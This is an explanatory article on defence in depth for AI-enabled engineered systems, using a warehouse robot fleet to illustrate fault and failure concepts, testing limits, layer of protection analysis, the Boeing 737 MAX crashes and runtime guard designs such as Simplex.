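# Defence in depth and failures from coupling in AI-enabled engineered systems

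## AI-enabled engineered systems and the two ways they fail

An AI-enabled engineered system is a machine or installation that people build for one purpose and that uses artificial intelligence (AI) for part of its work. Examples include self-driving shuttles and the robot fleets that move goods through warehouses. Because such systems can injure people, engineers protect the riskier parts with several layers of safeguards, so that no single failure causes an accident. This approach, called defence in depth, has long been normal practice in aviation and nuclear power. It still sometimes fails, either because layers that seem separate break down together or because parts that all work as designed interact to cause an accident.

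### A warehouse floor shared by people and robots

The running example is a warehouse where mobile robots carry goods among people. Its system design mostly follows the baseline in *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots* by Negri (2026), who heads a robotics safety centre at Amazon Robotics. Each robot has a forward-facing depth camera and a lidar, a laser scanner that sweeps the full circle thirty times a second with a range of about 25 metres. The AI perception component, a neural network, combines their data into a local model, which is the system's current picture of the objects and conditions around it. A path planner uses the local model to choose a route, and a motion controller turns the route into wheel commands, at speeds of up to 2 metres per second. A stop function runs a simple proximity check that either allows normal running or triggers an emergency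 stop.

Up to 40 robots work in one zone, day and night, alongside pickers and maintenance staff. A human supervisor sets the robots' missions and operating limits but receives only periodic logs, so a slow decline in the perception component could go unnoticed for some time. The example also includes a fleet manager, absent from Negri's control diagram, which assigns jobs and coordinates traffic for all the robots. The fleet manager may also use AI. *DeepFleet* (2025), a paper from Amazon Robotics, describes models for fleet coordination and planning that the company trained on the movements of hundreds of thousands of warehouse robots.

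### How much of the system is AI

In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), Robin Bloomfield of City St George's, University of London, and John Rushby of the research institute SRI International arrange systems along a continuum from "AI just does perception" to "AI does everything". Self-driving cars are near the first end because conventional engineering still makes up much of the vehicle. Systems that AI makes possible but that serve one specific purpose, such as logistics, come next. In systems further along, a general-purpose language model performs most of the functions and the rest is little more than a wrapper. Near the far end, a language model with a few instructions and the ability to operate a computer takes on almost any office task.

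The warehouse belongs with the specific-purpose systems, though warehouse products are moving along the continuum. Amazon's Proteus robot, which pulls carts weighing up to nearly 400 kilograms, works only in the dock areas of 25 US sites, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Amazon unveils new AI warehouse robot in US$12 billion Europe push* (2026). The next version, due in Europe in the first half of 2027, will work across whole warehouse floors and take conversational instructions, from which it will work out priority, route and timing. AI will then shape what the robot does as well as what it detects, so a loosely worded request could cause trouble.

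A specific purpose helps with safety because it lets engineers identify the hazards. A hazard is a circumstance with an unacceptable risk of leading to harm, and hazards arise where a machine interacts with its surroundings. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) compare the same humanoid robot in two workplaces. In a care home it may touch frail people who move unpredictably, so its makers must limit the force it can apply. In a factory the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, and the most important control may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work. Nobody could derive either measure from the robot alone. For the same reason, the US aviation regulator certifies aircraft, engines and propellers but never software by itself, as Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) point out in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*.

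Once engineers know what a system is for and where it will be used, they can turn hazards into specific limits. Negri starts from the loss to avoid, an injured or dead worker, and arrives at rules such as a top speed of 1 metre per second within 2 metres of a person and 0.5 metres per second within 1 metre. The makers of a general-purpose language model cannot do this because they would have to consider every possible task and setting. A narrow purpose also rules out some hazards. For example, a medical advice service does not need to let its language model answer questions about chemical weapons.

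Engineers can still miss identifiable hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby trace the accidents of modern aircraft to gaps in the system's requirements, and none to a failure to check that the software met its requirements, which suggests that choosing the right limits is harder than building to them.

### Fault, error and failure

Engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures. A fault is a defect or broken part, an error is the wrong internal state that the fault causes, and a failure is a departure from required behaviour. In the warehouse, dirt on a lidar window is a fault, a local model that omits a person is an error, and a robot that keeps driving towards that person has failed. The sequence can stop at any stage. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues set out the standard definitions in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004). They call a fault dormant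 until it produces an error, and they stress that many errors never reach the outside of the system. The sequence also repeats at each scale, because the failure of a component is a fault in the larger system around it.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, place these terms in a model with four states: working, error, safe failure and unsafe failure. In their railway example, a faulty train that stops has failed safely, and the operator takes it out of service. A train crash is an unsafe failure, and recovery may mean changing the signalling system. The table applies the model to the warehouse.

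| Change of state | Warehouse example | Strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Working to error | Dirt on the lidar leaves a person out of the local model | Fault avoidance aims to prevent this change |
| Error to working | The depth camera detects the person and the local model recovers | Fault tolerance |
| Error to safe failure | The stop function halts the robot in the aisle | Resilience, in the form of failure management |
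| Safe failure to working | Staff clean the lidar and restart the robot | Resilience, in the form of recovery |
| Error to unsafe failure | The robot hits the person | Fault tolerance and failure management aim to prevent this change |
| Unsafe failure to working | The company changes its traffic rules and reopens the zone | Resilience, at a high cost |

Makers of conventional safety-critical systems rely most on fault avoidance, use fault tolerance mainly for broken hardware and treat resilience as a last resort. For systems that contain AI, Bloomfield and Rushby shift the emphasis to fault tolerance. This strategy requires someone to define an error precisely enough for a machine to recognise it. A speed limit near people meets that requirement, which is another benefit of giving a system a specific purpose. Safe failures also have drawbacks. Negri lists a robot's inability to move as a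 hazard, and a robot that stops for people who are not there brings work to a halt.

### Component failure and system failure

A component failure begins when one part does not meet its specification. In one of Negri's scenarios, a lidar slowly degrades until its signal strength in decibels is barely half what it was, and the perception component becomes less accurate. No alarm sounds, and the motion controller does not issue a stop command when a person is within braking distance. An engineer who inspected the robot could identify the faulty part.

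A system failure arises from interactions among parts that may each meet their own specifications. Negri requires the motion controller to issue its stop command within 100 milliseconds of detecting a person, in at least 95 percent of cases. In a busy area with 15 people and 8 other robots, the component delays add up to 116 milliseconds, although every component stays within its own allowance. At full speed, the robot travels only about 3 centimetres in the extra 16 milliseconds. In another scenario, where the fleet has outgrown its design, the delay reaches 180 milliseconds and the robot travels 36 centimetres before the command is issued. Both scenarios come from an analysis, not from accident reports, but they show how a robot can pass every component test and still stop late.

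Leveson's *STPA Handbook*, a guide to a method of hazard analysis, likewise treats unsafe interactions as a cause of accidents in their own right, alongside broken parts. Bloomfield and Rushby's examples of system failure include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, the loss of Air France flight 447 and the CrowdStrike software outage. They add that the two kinds of failure often mix, when a component fault sets off a system failure. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes fit that description because a single sensor could give a false reading and the designers had not dealt with how the rest of the aircraft would respond.

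The two kinds of failure are harder to tell apart in systems with learned components. A perception component might miss workers in yellow vests because its training data contained too few of them. Negri classifies this case as "no component failure", even though the component's job is to detect people and it did not. Whether it counts as a component failure depends on the specification. Negri's specification requires the detection of at least 98 percent of hazards across 50,000 test scenarios, so a component could miss the workers in yellow vests, stay within the 1,000 permitted misses and still meet it.

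### Why testing cannot settle the matter

The obvious remedy is to test the robots until everyone is satisfied. For very rare failures this cannot work, and the reason is arithmetic. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) worked it out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. They assume that failures arrive at a constant but unknown rate. A tester runs the system for t₀ hours and observes no failure, which makes high rates less believable and low ones more so. Averaging over all the rates that remain believable gives the chance of a further t hours without failure:

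((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))ᵃ

The numbers a and b represent what the tester had reason to believe before the test. For a tester with no prior knowledge, a is 1 and b is 0, and the expression simplifies to t₀ / (t₀ + t). This equals one half when t equals t₀, so a thousand hours without failure justifies a 50% chance of another thousand without failure, and a 10% chance of another nine thousand.

Commercial aviation requires catastrophic failures to be rarer than about one in a billion flying hours, because none should occur in the whole working life of an aircraft type. By the rule of even odds, supporting that figure through testing would take about a billion hours without failure. Bloomfield and Rushby put that at around 115,000 years, and testing a thousand copies in parallel would still take more than a century.

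A warehouse might accept a less strict target, say one failure in a million hours. A full zone of 40 robots, running without a break, would need almost three years to collect a million hours, with no failures or software changes in that time. Very large fleets collect hours faster, and Negri writes of AI robotics at a scale of more than a million machines. A million robots in constant use would pass a billion hours in about six weeks, but they would collect those hours working among people, after the decision to deploy. A larger fleet also needs a stricter target, because even at one failure per billion hours, a million robots would produce almost nine failures a year.

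All these calculations assume that the tests resemble real use and that conditions will not change. Negri describes a warehouse whose lighting shifts to a cooler colour over three months, while the perception component's accuracy falls from 98.2 to 91.7 percent. Test hours from before the change would provide little evidence of how the robots perform after it.

### Why the burden moves to architecture

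Aircraft do meet their target, so something other than testing must supply the confidence. The formula represents this as b, which acts like a number of failure-free hours credited before testing begins. Engineers justify b by understanding how the software works and showing why it behaves correctly in every case that matters. In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby, an assessor who is 95 percent confident that a system contains no faults can treat n failure-free hours of testing as support for about another 10n. Ten thousand hours of failure-free tests would then support the first hundred thousand hours of service, and experience from that service would help to support the hours that follow.

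This credit is hard to justify for learned components. Training sets millions or billions of numerical weights by experiment, and nobody writes down a reason why the result should be right for every input. When Bloomfield and Rushby revised their report in June 2025, they noted progress in linking concepts to groups of artificial neurons but judged it well short of what assurance requires, though that judgement may become outdated. Even if a perception component failed less than once in a billion hours, its makers would have no way to show it, so the argument does not depend on AI being unreliable.

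The remaining option is to design the system so that its safety does not depend on the learned part alone. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating mission-critical engineering, describes one such arrangement in aircraft flight control and spacecraft, in which a complex, unverified component may act only while a simpler, verified one supervises it. In the warehouse, the supervisor would be a guard, a component that checks the AI's behaviour during operation and can override it. However, the guard also has to detect people, and it may need AI to do so.

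Engineers use defence in depth to avoid relying on a single safeguard. They build in several protective layers so that an accident requires more than one of them to fail. Civil aviation rules apply this idea by requiring that no single fault can cause a catastrophe. However, each layer is also another part that can fail or introduce new hazards.

Two properties of the whole system affect how much protection the layers provide, and both come from the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents". Interactive complexity is the degree to which parts can affect one another in unplanned ways that are hard to see, as when a passing robot blocks another's lidar for a fraction of a second just as a person steps into the gap. Tight coupling means that parts depend on one another with so little slack that a disturbance in one reaches others before anyone can intervene. If robots follow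 one another closely down a narrow aisle, an emergency stop at the front disrupts every robot behind it, and a supervisor who relies on periodic logs learns of it afterwards.

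## How layers of protection are arranged and counted

Nuclear power plants, for example, divide protection among three automatic systems that act in a fixed order.

### The nuclear ladder

A control system adjusts the reactor from minute to minute so that the plant produces power efficiently and safely, and on most days no other system has to act. If conditions start to drift, a limitation system acts to keep the plant within the range in which it can safely go on operating. For example, it may hold down reactor power or coolant pressure before either reaches the point that would trigger a shutdown. If the plant crosses a safety limit anyway, a shutdown system stops the reactor.

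Of the three systems, the shutdown system needs the strongest evidence because it guarantees that the plant meets its safety goals. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that builders also take care over the control and limitation systems, but neither has to provide that guarantee.

The limitation system is still worth having. An emergency shutdown is disruptive and expensive, and may need expert operators to complete it. A system that prevents most shutdowns saves money and reduces how often safety depends entirely on the last layer.

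A warehouse could have a similar sequence of layers. The path planner would be the control system, a speed limiter that enforced Negri's limits near people would be the limitation system, and the stop function would be the shutdown system. A robot with a limiter slows down as a picker approaches and keeps working, whereas the first response of a robot without one might be an emergency stop that blocks the aisle.

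Bloomfield and Rushby describe the same benefit in a self-driving car. The main AI system might classify an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepare to drive over it, while a simple emergency backup would detect an unknown obstacle at close range and brake hard. A middle layer that treats every unknown object as an obstacle could change lanes in good time.

### Five levels of defence

*Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), places these systems in a longer sequence of five levels, each of which takes effect if the previous one fails. The last column of the table adds warehouse counterparts for illustration.

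| Level | Objective | Main means in a nuclear plant | Warehouse counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent abnormal operation and failures | Conservative design, high-quality construction and operation | Separate walkways, well-maintained robots |
| 2 | Control abnormal operation and detect failures | Control, limiting and protection systems, surveillance | Speed limits near people, checks for a dirty lidar |
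| 3 | Control the accidents that designers planned for | Engineered safety features, accident procedures | Emergency stop, contact bumper |
| 4 | Control severe conditions and limit their consequences | Complementary measures, accident management | Staff cut power to the zone and free a trapped person |
| 5 | Reduce the harm from a large radioactive release | Off-site emergency response | First aid and an ambulance |

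The levels protect the physical barriers between the radioactive material and the public: the fuel, its metal cladding, the boundary of the cooling system and the containment structure. Early versions of the concept had three levels. Investigations of severe accidents, including Three Mile Island in 1979, led the industry to add accident management and emergency response.

Prevention comes first because a plant generally performs worse once it has left normal conditions, which makes later measures less effective and harder to predict. The IAEA does not allow an operator to keep a plant running without one element of its defences on the grounds that the others remain, nor does it accept accident management as an excuse for poor design at an earlier level. Independent levels are not feasible for a few events, such as a sudden rupture of the reactor pressure vessel, so designers add precautions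 within the levels they have, including better materials, regular inspection and wider safety margins.

The boundaries between levels are partly a matter of convention. The IAEA's *Assessment of Defence in Depth for Nuclear Power Plants* (2024) gives two ways of dividing levels 3 and 4. Accidents that go beyond what the plant's basic design covers but have not yet melted the core fall in a second part of level 3 under one approach and in level 4 under the other. The choice could matter in practice because the IAEA wants levels 3 and 4 in particular to be as independent of each other as is reasonably practicable.

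### The single-failure criterion and the Boeing 737 MAX

A layered design should at least meet the single-failure criterion, which requires a safety system to perform its function even if any one of its parts fails. Engineers often meet it through redundancy, such as by installing two pumps where one would be enough. The IAEA applies the same idea to a whole plant, so that no single technical, human or organisational failure should be able to cause harm. The equivalent aviation rule is narrower because it requires only that no single failure cause a catastrophe.

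The Boeing 737 MAX won approval even though its design breached the criterion. The aircraft's new engines tended to push its nose up at a high angle of attack, which is the angle at which the aircraft meets the oncoming air. Boeing therefore added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which tilted the horizontal part of the tail to bring the nose down. MCAS did not use AI. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but a high reading from either one was enough to activate the software, according to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US accident investigator, the NTSB.

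On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right. The software pushed the nose down more than 20 times in one six-minute period, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 the following March, the left sensor read about 59 degrees higher than the right, and 157 people died. The US aviation regulator, the FAA (2020), reviewed the aircraft and listed reliance on a single sensor as the first safety issue that Boeing had to fix.

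The weakness passed certification because of how Boeing classified the hazard. Boeing rated unintended activation of MCAS as "major", two steps below "catastrophic", because it assumed that pilots would promptly recognise and correct it, in effect counting them as the second layer. The rule against single faults covers only catastrophic hazards, so it did not apply.

Boeing had checked this assumption in a flight simulator, but the tests reproduced only the movement of the tail, not the sensor fault that caused it. In flight, the false reading also made the control column shake and set off warnings about airspeed and altitude. Boeing had assumed that crews would start the right emergency procedure at once, but the NTSB concluded that this combination of alerts did not prompt them to do so. The sensor fault therefore made it harder for the pilots to respond to the problem it had caused. According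 to AVweb's *Lion Air*, Indonesian investigators likewise found that Boeing's mistaken assumptions had led it to accept input from one sensor as adequate.

The redesigned software uses both sensors, activates only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and stops moving the tail while the pilots still have enough control to counter it. A separate monitor detects and stops wrong tail commands from the flight computers. These changes resemble the nuclear ladder in providing better control, a limit and a cut-off. The FAA also required that safe flight after any foreseeable failure of this part of the aircraft no longer depend on the crew carrying out an emergency procedure quickly.

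### Layer of protection analysis

The single-failure criterion gives a yes or no answer, so it cannot show whether two layers are enough or how much a third would add. Chemical engineers estimate this with layer of protection analysis. They start with an initiating event, the occurrence that would lead to an accident if nothing stopped it. They then multiply its frequency by each layer's probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that the layer does not work when it is called on:

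accident frequency = f × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Here f is the number of initiating events per year, and p₁ to pₙ are the failure probabilities of the n layers. A full analysis repeats the calculation for every initiating event and adds the results.

In the warehouse, the initiating event could be a person stepping into a robot's path. The planner should steer the robot around the person. If it does not, a laser safety scanner should trigger the stop function and halt the robot. As a last resort, a contact bumper cuts power to the wheels when something touches it. All the numbers in this example are illustrative.

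| Stage | Probability of failure on demand | Events per year that remain |
|---|---|---|
| A person steps into the robot's path | – | 10 |
| Planner | 0.1 | 1 |
| Safety scanner | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Contact bumper | 0.1 | 0.001 |

The result is 0.001 accidents a year, or one in a thousand years. The right-hand column also shows how often each layer has to act. There are ten demands a year on the planner but only one on the scanner, because the planner handles the other nine. The limitation system in a nuclear plant similarly reduces how often the shutdown system has to act.

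Deciding which layers to count takes more skill than the multiplication. An analyst may credit a layer only if it can prevent the accident by itself and in time. The contact bumper qualifies if the robot is moving slowly enough to stop before the contact injures anyone, so a reliability figure measured at walking pace would not apply at 2 metres per second. A human supervisor who receives only periodic logs does not qualify, because the logs may arrive too late for the supervisor to prevent the accident.

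The layer must also be independent of the initiating event and of every other credited layer. If the planner steers a robot at someone, the planner's failure is the initiating event, so the planner cannot also count as protection. The 737 MAX pilots would not have counted as an independent layer either, because the sensor fault that activated MCAS also set off the other alerts.

Finally, auditors must be able to use tests and records to check that the layer is as reliable as the analyst assumes. In the chemical industry, analysts usually credit an ordinary control system with a failure probability no lower than 0.1, however well it seems to perform. The same caution is appropriate for a planner that relies on a learned perception component.

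Now suppose that the planner and the safety scanner both depend on sensors at the same height on the front of the robot. A stack of pallets at the corner of an aisle hides a picker from both. The planner is then no help in the very cases where the scanner fails, so the analyst removes it from the calculation:

10 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.01

The estimate rises to one accident in a hundred years, although nothing about the robot has changed. A company with a hundred such zones would then expect an accident every year instead of every ten years.

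Removing the planner means assuming that it misses everyone the scanner misses. This is the worst case for the pair, and the true figure probably lies between the two results. The crude rule is useful because few companies could measure how often the two layers fail together.

The company could restore the original figure by adding a ceiling camera with a different view and a failure probability of 0.1, or by fencing off part of the aisle so that people step into a robot's path once a year instead of ten times. Both measures have the same effect on the calculated figure, but a fence does not have to detect anyone and is much easier to inspect.

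Layers also make testing easier. Nobody can test a robot for a billion hours before it goes to work, but a team can run 300 tests in which a dummy moves into its path. If the scanner detects the dummy every time, the team can be about 95 percent confident that the scanner fails on no more than one demand in a hundred, provided the tests resemble real events. The IAEA similarly says that when a nuclear plant has several independent levels, each component needs only moderate reliability, and engineers can estimate its failure rate from experience. With fewer levels, or levels that are not fully independent, each component must be more reliable, and evidence of that reliability becomes scarce.

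The benefit of using two systems depends on their failures being independent. If they are, two systems that each fail once in 10,000 demands would both fail on the same demand once in 100 million. Bloomfield and Rushby call this argument simplistic because no feasible test can show that the failures are independent enough to justify it.

### Partitioning and fault containment

Layers on the same robot share a chassis, a battery and often a computer, so designers have to work to keep them independent. One method is partitioning, which separates the critical parts of a system from the rest so that a fault elsewhere cannot interfere with them. If the stop function ran on the same processor as the planner, the planner could delay the stop command by using up the processor's time. Designers can prevent this by giving the stop function its own processor, power supply and connection to the brakes.

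Each such compartment is a fault containment region, a part of the system whose boundary keeps faults from spreading. Nuclear engineers apply the same principle to buildings by dividing a plant into fire zones and keeping safety equipment physically apart from its backup, so that one fire cannot destroy both.

Partitioning also keeps the critical part small. Complexity causes faults and makes them harder to find, so a simple stop function is easier to justify than one that also plans routes. Engineers must check that anything extra in the critical part is harmless, such as the unused parts of a software library installed for a few trigonometric functions.

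Some functions that seem unimportant belong inside the protected area. Bloomfield and Rushby include logging because investigators need reliable records after a failure. They cite the British Post Office's Horizon computer system, whose failures were hard to prove. If a robot's crash also destroyed its sensor records, its owner could only guess which layer had failed.

These boundaries are difficult to build. A drawing may show two separate boxes, but the operating system and communication links have to keep them separate in practice. Bloomfield and Rushby advise designers to use only well-proven techniques, not home-made ones.

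A perfect boundary between two layers stops a fault from spreading, but it does not make them independent, because the same fault can still arise on both sides. Two identical scanners with the same software mistake will fail on the same occasion, however far apart they are. The IAEA therefore recommends diversity as well as separation. Diversity means building redundant parts differently so that they are less likely to fail together.

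Shared information causes a similar problem. Some safety functions proposed for self-driving cars check the planner's actions against the same local model that the planner uses. If the perception component misses a pedestrian, the pedestrian is absent from both calculations, and the safety function provides no protection, even if it runs on a separate computer.

### The Swiss cheese model

The psychologist James Reason devised the best-known picture of layered protection, in which each layer is a slice of Swiss cheese and the holes are its weaknesses. An accident happens when holes in every slice line up and a hazard passes through. Some holes come from active failures, which are mistakes by people who work directly with the system. Others come from latent conditions, which designers, managers or maintenance staff may have created years earlier. The holes also open, close and move over time.

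The Lion Air crash fits this picture well. *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019) summarises the official Indonesian report, which listed nine contributing factors and found that Boeing's part would not have been enough to cause the accident without the others. A repair shop had left an undetected calibration error in the replacement sensor. An alert meant to show that the two sensors disagreed worked only if the airline had chosen an optional display. The pilots did not know that MCAS existed. One layer of protection had worked on the aircraft's previous flight, when a different crew faced the same fault. They switched off the electric trim that MCAS used to move the tail, flew on by hand and landed safely.

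People who work on general-purpose AI have also adopted the Swiss cheese model. In *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) cited it as aviation's version of defence in depth and urged AI developers to use several independent safeguards. In their 2025 revision, Bloomfield and Rushby noted that the interim scientific report for the Seoul AI summit had also highlighted the model, and described it as a combination of diversity and defence in depth. For a company that deploys a language model, the slices might be safety training, output filters and user monitoring. The image conveys that imperfect safeguards can be useful together, which matters for AI because none of its safeguards is close to perfect.

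However, the picture does not show how large the holes are, so it cannot show whether three slices are enough. It also encourages people to imagine that the holes are scattered at random. In 1961 a US bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two nuclear bombs. Ee and colleagues recount that one of the bombs had four safety mechanisms. The fall disengaged one, the break-up of the aircraft disabled two more, and only the last prevented a detonation. A diagram of the bomb's protections would have shown four slices, but not that a single accident could remove three of them.

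A protective layer also acts on the system and can cause harm, unlike an inert slice in the Swiss cheese model. A fire suppression system creates new hazards if it fails. Boeing added MCAS to improve the 737 MAX's handling, and it became the source of the danger in both crashes.

Finally, the model leads investigators to look for a hole in each slice, but some accidents happen without one. For example, small delays that are each acceptable can add up to a late stop and a collision.

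## Guarding an AI component while it runs

A guard checks an AI component's decisions many times a second, before the machine carries them out. Engineers used guards long before they used AI, and gave them many names. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025) lists "safety kernels", "safety bags" and "guardian agents", among others.

### The guard cycle

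Suppose that the planner in a warehouse robot issues a command to continue down an aisle at 2 metres per second, and a picker is standing further along. The guard then works through six steps:

1. It reads the robot's speed, its load and the distance to the nearest object.
2. It predicts where the robot will be at the next check if it obeys the planner, and how much room it will then need to stop.
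3. It compares that distance with the room available.
4. If there is too little room, it overrides the planner by blocking the command.
5. The robot carries out its fallback, which here means braking to a halt.
6. Once the way is clear, the guard hands control back to the planner.

Without the prediction, the guard would act too late. The lidar scans thirty times a second, so a robot at full speed travels almost 7 centimetres between scans. If it barely has room to stop at one scan, it may have too little by the next.

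An override can restrict a system without stopping it. Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, designed a guard with graded responses for a car that reads road signs. They added haze and blur of different strengths to images of signs, measured how accurately the car's classifier read each batch, and trained a second network to recognise the conditions associated with each level of accuracy. If the expected accuracy is above 70 percent, the car drives normally. Between 40 and 70 percent, it keeps to a lower top speed, which gives it more time to collect data. Below 40 percent, it stops or hands over to a person.

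Handing control back to the AI can be difficult. *A Reference Architecture for Autonomous Networks* (2025) describes a similar cycle for AI that runs a network, in which a trusted system takes over when the AI fails and the AI regains control once it recovers. According to the paper, the speed and smoothness of the switch can raise significant technical problems. A robot that stopped and restarted at the same distance from a picker would lurch every time the picker shifted their weight. Designers can avoid this by requiring more room to restart than to keep moving, and by making the robot wait until the way has been clear for a few seconds.

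### The stopping condition

For a robot whose fallback is to brake, the safety limit comes from school physics. The robot travels at full speed until the brakes act, then slows to a halt, and the gap ahead must be longer than both distances together:

gap > v × t + v² / (2a)

Here v is the speed, t is the reaction time and a is the deceleration. In this example, a robot moves at 2 metres per second, with a reaction time of 100 milliseconds (Negri's limit for issuing a stop command) and an assumed deceleration of 2 metres per second squared. It covers 0.2 metres before braking and 1 metre while braking, so the guard must act while the gap is more than 1.2 metres. The table changes one condition at a time. Its figures are illustrative, apart from the speed and the two reaction times.

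| Condition | Gap needed |
|---|---|
| Robot at 2 metres per second | 1.2 m |
| Half the speed | 0.35 m |
| Reaction time of 180 milliseconds | 1.36 m |
| Half the braking, as with a heavy load or a wet floor | 2.2 m |
| Picker walking towards the robot at 1.5 metres per second | 2.85 m |

Speed matters most because braking distance grows with the square of speed, which is why Negri's limits slow robots down near people. A wrong assumption about the brakes also matters more than a slow computer. A guard that used braking figures for an empty robot would let a loaded one come a metre too close.

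The condition also limits the robot's speed where its view is blocked. If a picker could appear from behind a stack of pallets half a metre ahead, the robot can stop in time only if it is moving slower than about 1.2 metres per second, even if the picker stands still after stepping out. A lidar with a range of 25 metres does not help, because the pallets block its view.

### Simplex and related designs

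The best-known design for a guard is Simplex, which Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed in the 1990s so that engineers could upgrade control software without putting the machine at risk. A complex controller normally runs the machine because it performs better than the simple, thoroughly verified controller kept as a backup. A decision module monitors the machine's state and switches to the backup when necessary.

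Most of the engineering goes into deciding when to switch. Engineers work out the set of states from which the simple controller can always bring the machine back to safety, and the decision module must switch before the machine leaves that set. The stopping condition defines such a set for the warehouse robot. At 2 metres per second, a gap of 1.3 metres is inside the set, while a gap of 1.1 metres is outside it because even perfect braking could not stop the robot in time. As long as the machine stays inside the set, the simple controller can recover it whatever the complex controller does. Simplex is attractive for AI because engineers can make the safety argument without claiming anything about how the complex controller works.

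Sha gave the Boeing 777 as an example from before machine learning. Its normal flight controller suited the new aircraft, while its backup used the well-tried control laws of the Boeing 747. Other researchers have since built a "neural Simplex", which switches from a learned controller to a simpler, safe one. Ferreira and colleagues would like to extend the design to learned perception but expect this to be difficult, because a simple controller also needs data on where things are, and in many settings only AI can supply it.

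Developers of self-driving cars often use a related pattern in which a doer proposes an action, a checker approves or rejects it, and a fallback takes over after a rejection. The doer can be an unverified neural network, so spending on assurance can focus on the checker and the fallback, which must be reliable enough for the hazard. Designers must also allow for the checker crashing, commonly by requiring it to keep sending an approval signal and treating silence as a rejection. The fallback on a warehouse robot can be little more than a spring that applies the brakes when the signal stops, but a car on a motorway needs a fallback with its own power, steering and sensors that can run long enough to bring the car to a safe place.

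Aviation has a published practice for this, ASTM F3269. The 2017 edition covered unmanned aircraft, and the 2021 edition extended it to aircraft systems in general, under the name run-time assurance. The practice surrounds a complex function, which may be a learned one, with a safety monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions. For a delivery drone, recovery could mean hovering, flying home or landing at once. The complex function does not have to meet the usual development standards, but the parts around it do, at a level that depends on the hazard. An input manager also checks the data before the monitor uses them. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes show why this check matters, since MCAS worked as its designers intended but acted on a false reading.

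### From no guard to several

Designs differ in how much their safety argument depends on AI. Bloomfield and Rushby want it to depend on AI as little as possible, with a hierarchy of simpler systems guarding the learned parts. The designs below go from least to most guarded.

| Arrangement | What it adds | Can engineers assure it? |
|---|---|---|
| One AI component turns sensor data directly into wheel commands | Nothing, since there is no guard | No, because only tests can support it |
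| AI builds a local model, and a conventional planner uses it | A planner that people can inspect | The planner, but not the local model |
| A guard checks the planner against the same local model | Protection from bad plans | Against planning mistakes only |
| A guard without AI uses its own sensors or stored limits | Protection at any limit that it can measure | Yes, for those limits |
| A guard has its own AI perception | A second chance to detect a person | Only with evidence that the two perception components rarely miss the same person |
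| Several AI guards each cover narrow conditions | A smaller task for each guard | More easily, if the system can reliably identify the conditions |
| A guard without AI backs up the AI guards | A last layer that does not depend on learning | Yes for the last layer, within its limits |

A guard without AI is the easiest to trust. A geofence, for example, compares a vehicle's position with a stored boundary and intervenes before the vehicle crosses it. A virtual cage does the same for a robot arm that must stay within a fixed volume. In the warehouse, a geofence could keep robots off the pedestrian walkways. For a robot at full speed, it would have to act 1.2 metres before the boundary. It would also need to get the robot's position from floor markers or a similar source, because if the position came from the AI perception component, the safety argument would depend on the AI again. The geofence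 would not protect a picker who stepped off the walkway.

A laser scanner does protect that picker. Ferreira and colleagues describe a rule for industrial robots that compares the braking distance with the distance to any obstacle that a laser detects. The rule needs no AI because it treats every obstacle alike. That would not suit their example of emergency braking in a car, where the car should stop for a pedestrian but only slow slightly for another moving vehicle. A laser alone cannot distinguish the two, so the car would stop for everything. Nobody can write a rule that identifies a pedestrian from raw camera pixels either, so designers must accept many stops or use AI in the guard.

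Letting the guard use the planner's local model saves work, but it exposes the guard to any errors in that model. Suppose that the perception component misses a picker standing 1 metre ahead of the robot, and that the next object in the local model is a rack 8 metres away. The planner proposes to continue at 2 metres per second. The guard calculates that the robot needs 1.2 metres to stop, finds 8 metres available in the model and approves the command. The robot hits the picker even though the guard's software has no bug and its arithmetic is correct.

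Such a guard is still useful because planners also make mistakes. If the local model included the picker and the planner still proposed driving at them, the guard would block the command. Engineers who also credit the guard with catching perception errors are counting one perception component twice, because the guard and the planner both rely on it.

To catch a person the main system has missed, the guard needs to perceive the scene independently. It could use a second camera with a separately trained network, and a disagreement between the two networks would count as a warning. Bloomfield and Rushby accept AI in guards on the condition that it is diverse from the main system and demonstrably more reliable. Both conditions are demanding. One objection to the second is that a company able to demonstrate such reliable perception could use it to drive the robot. The usual answer is that the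 guard has a smaller task. It only has to establish whether the next couple of metres are free, whereas the main system must identify objects, predict their movements and choose a route. The guard also has to stay switched on. Uber had switched off the factory-fitted emergency braking in the test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018.

### Guards for narrow conditions

Designers can narrow the guard's task further by dividing up the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which a system is meant and approved to operate. Bloomfield and Rushby call the pieces micro-ODDs and propose a specialised guard for each. For example, one guard might work only in straight aisles under normal lighting, and another only at the loading dock by day.

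A guard can be simpler if it only has to work in a straight warehouse aisle, where the floor is grey, the racks stand in known places and little else belongs there. Instead of recognising people, it can compare the strip of floor ahead with how that strip looks when empty, and reject anything that differs. A crouching worker in a yellow vest is then no harder to detect than a standing one in blue. Engineers can also test this guard far more thoroughly than one that must work everywhere, because a few hundred well-chosen trials cover a large share of what can happen in an empty aisle. The same guard would be useless at the dock, where trucks and sunlight change the scene all day.

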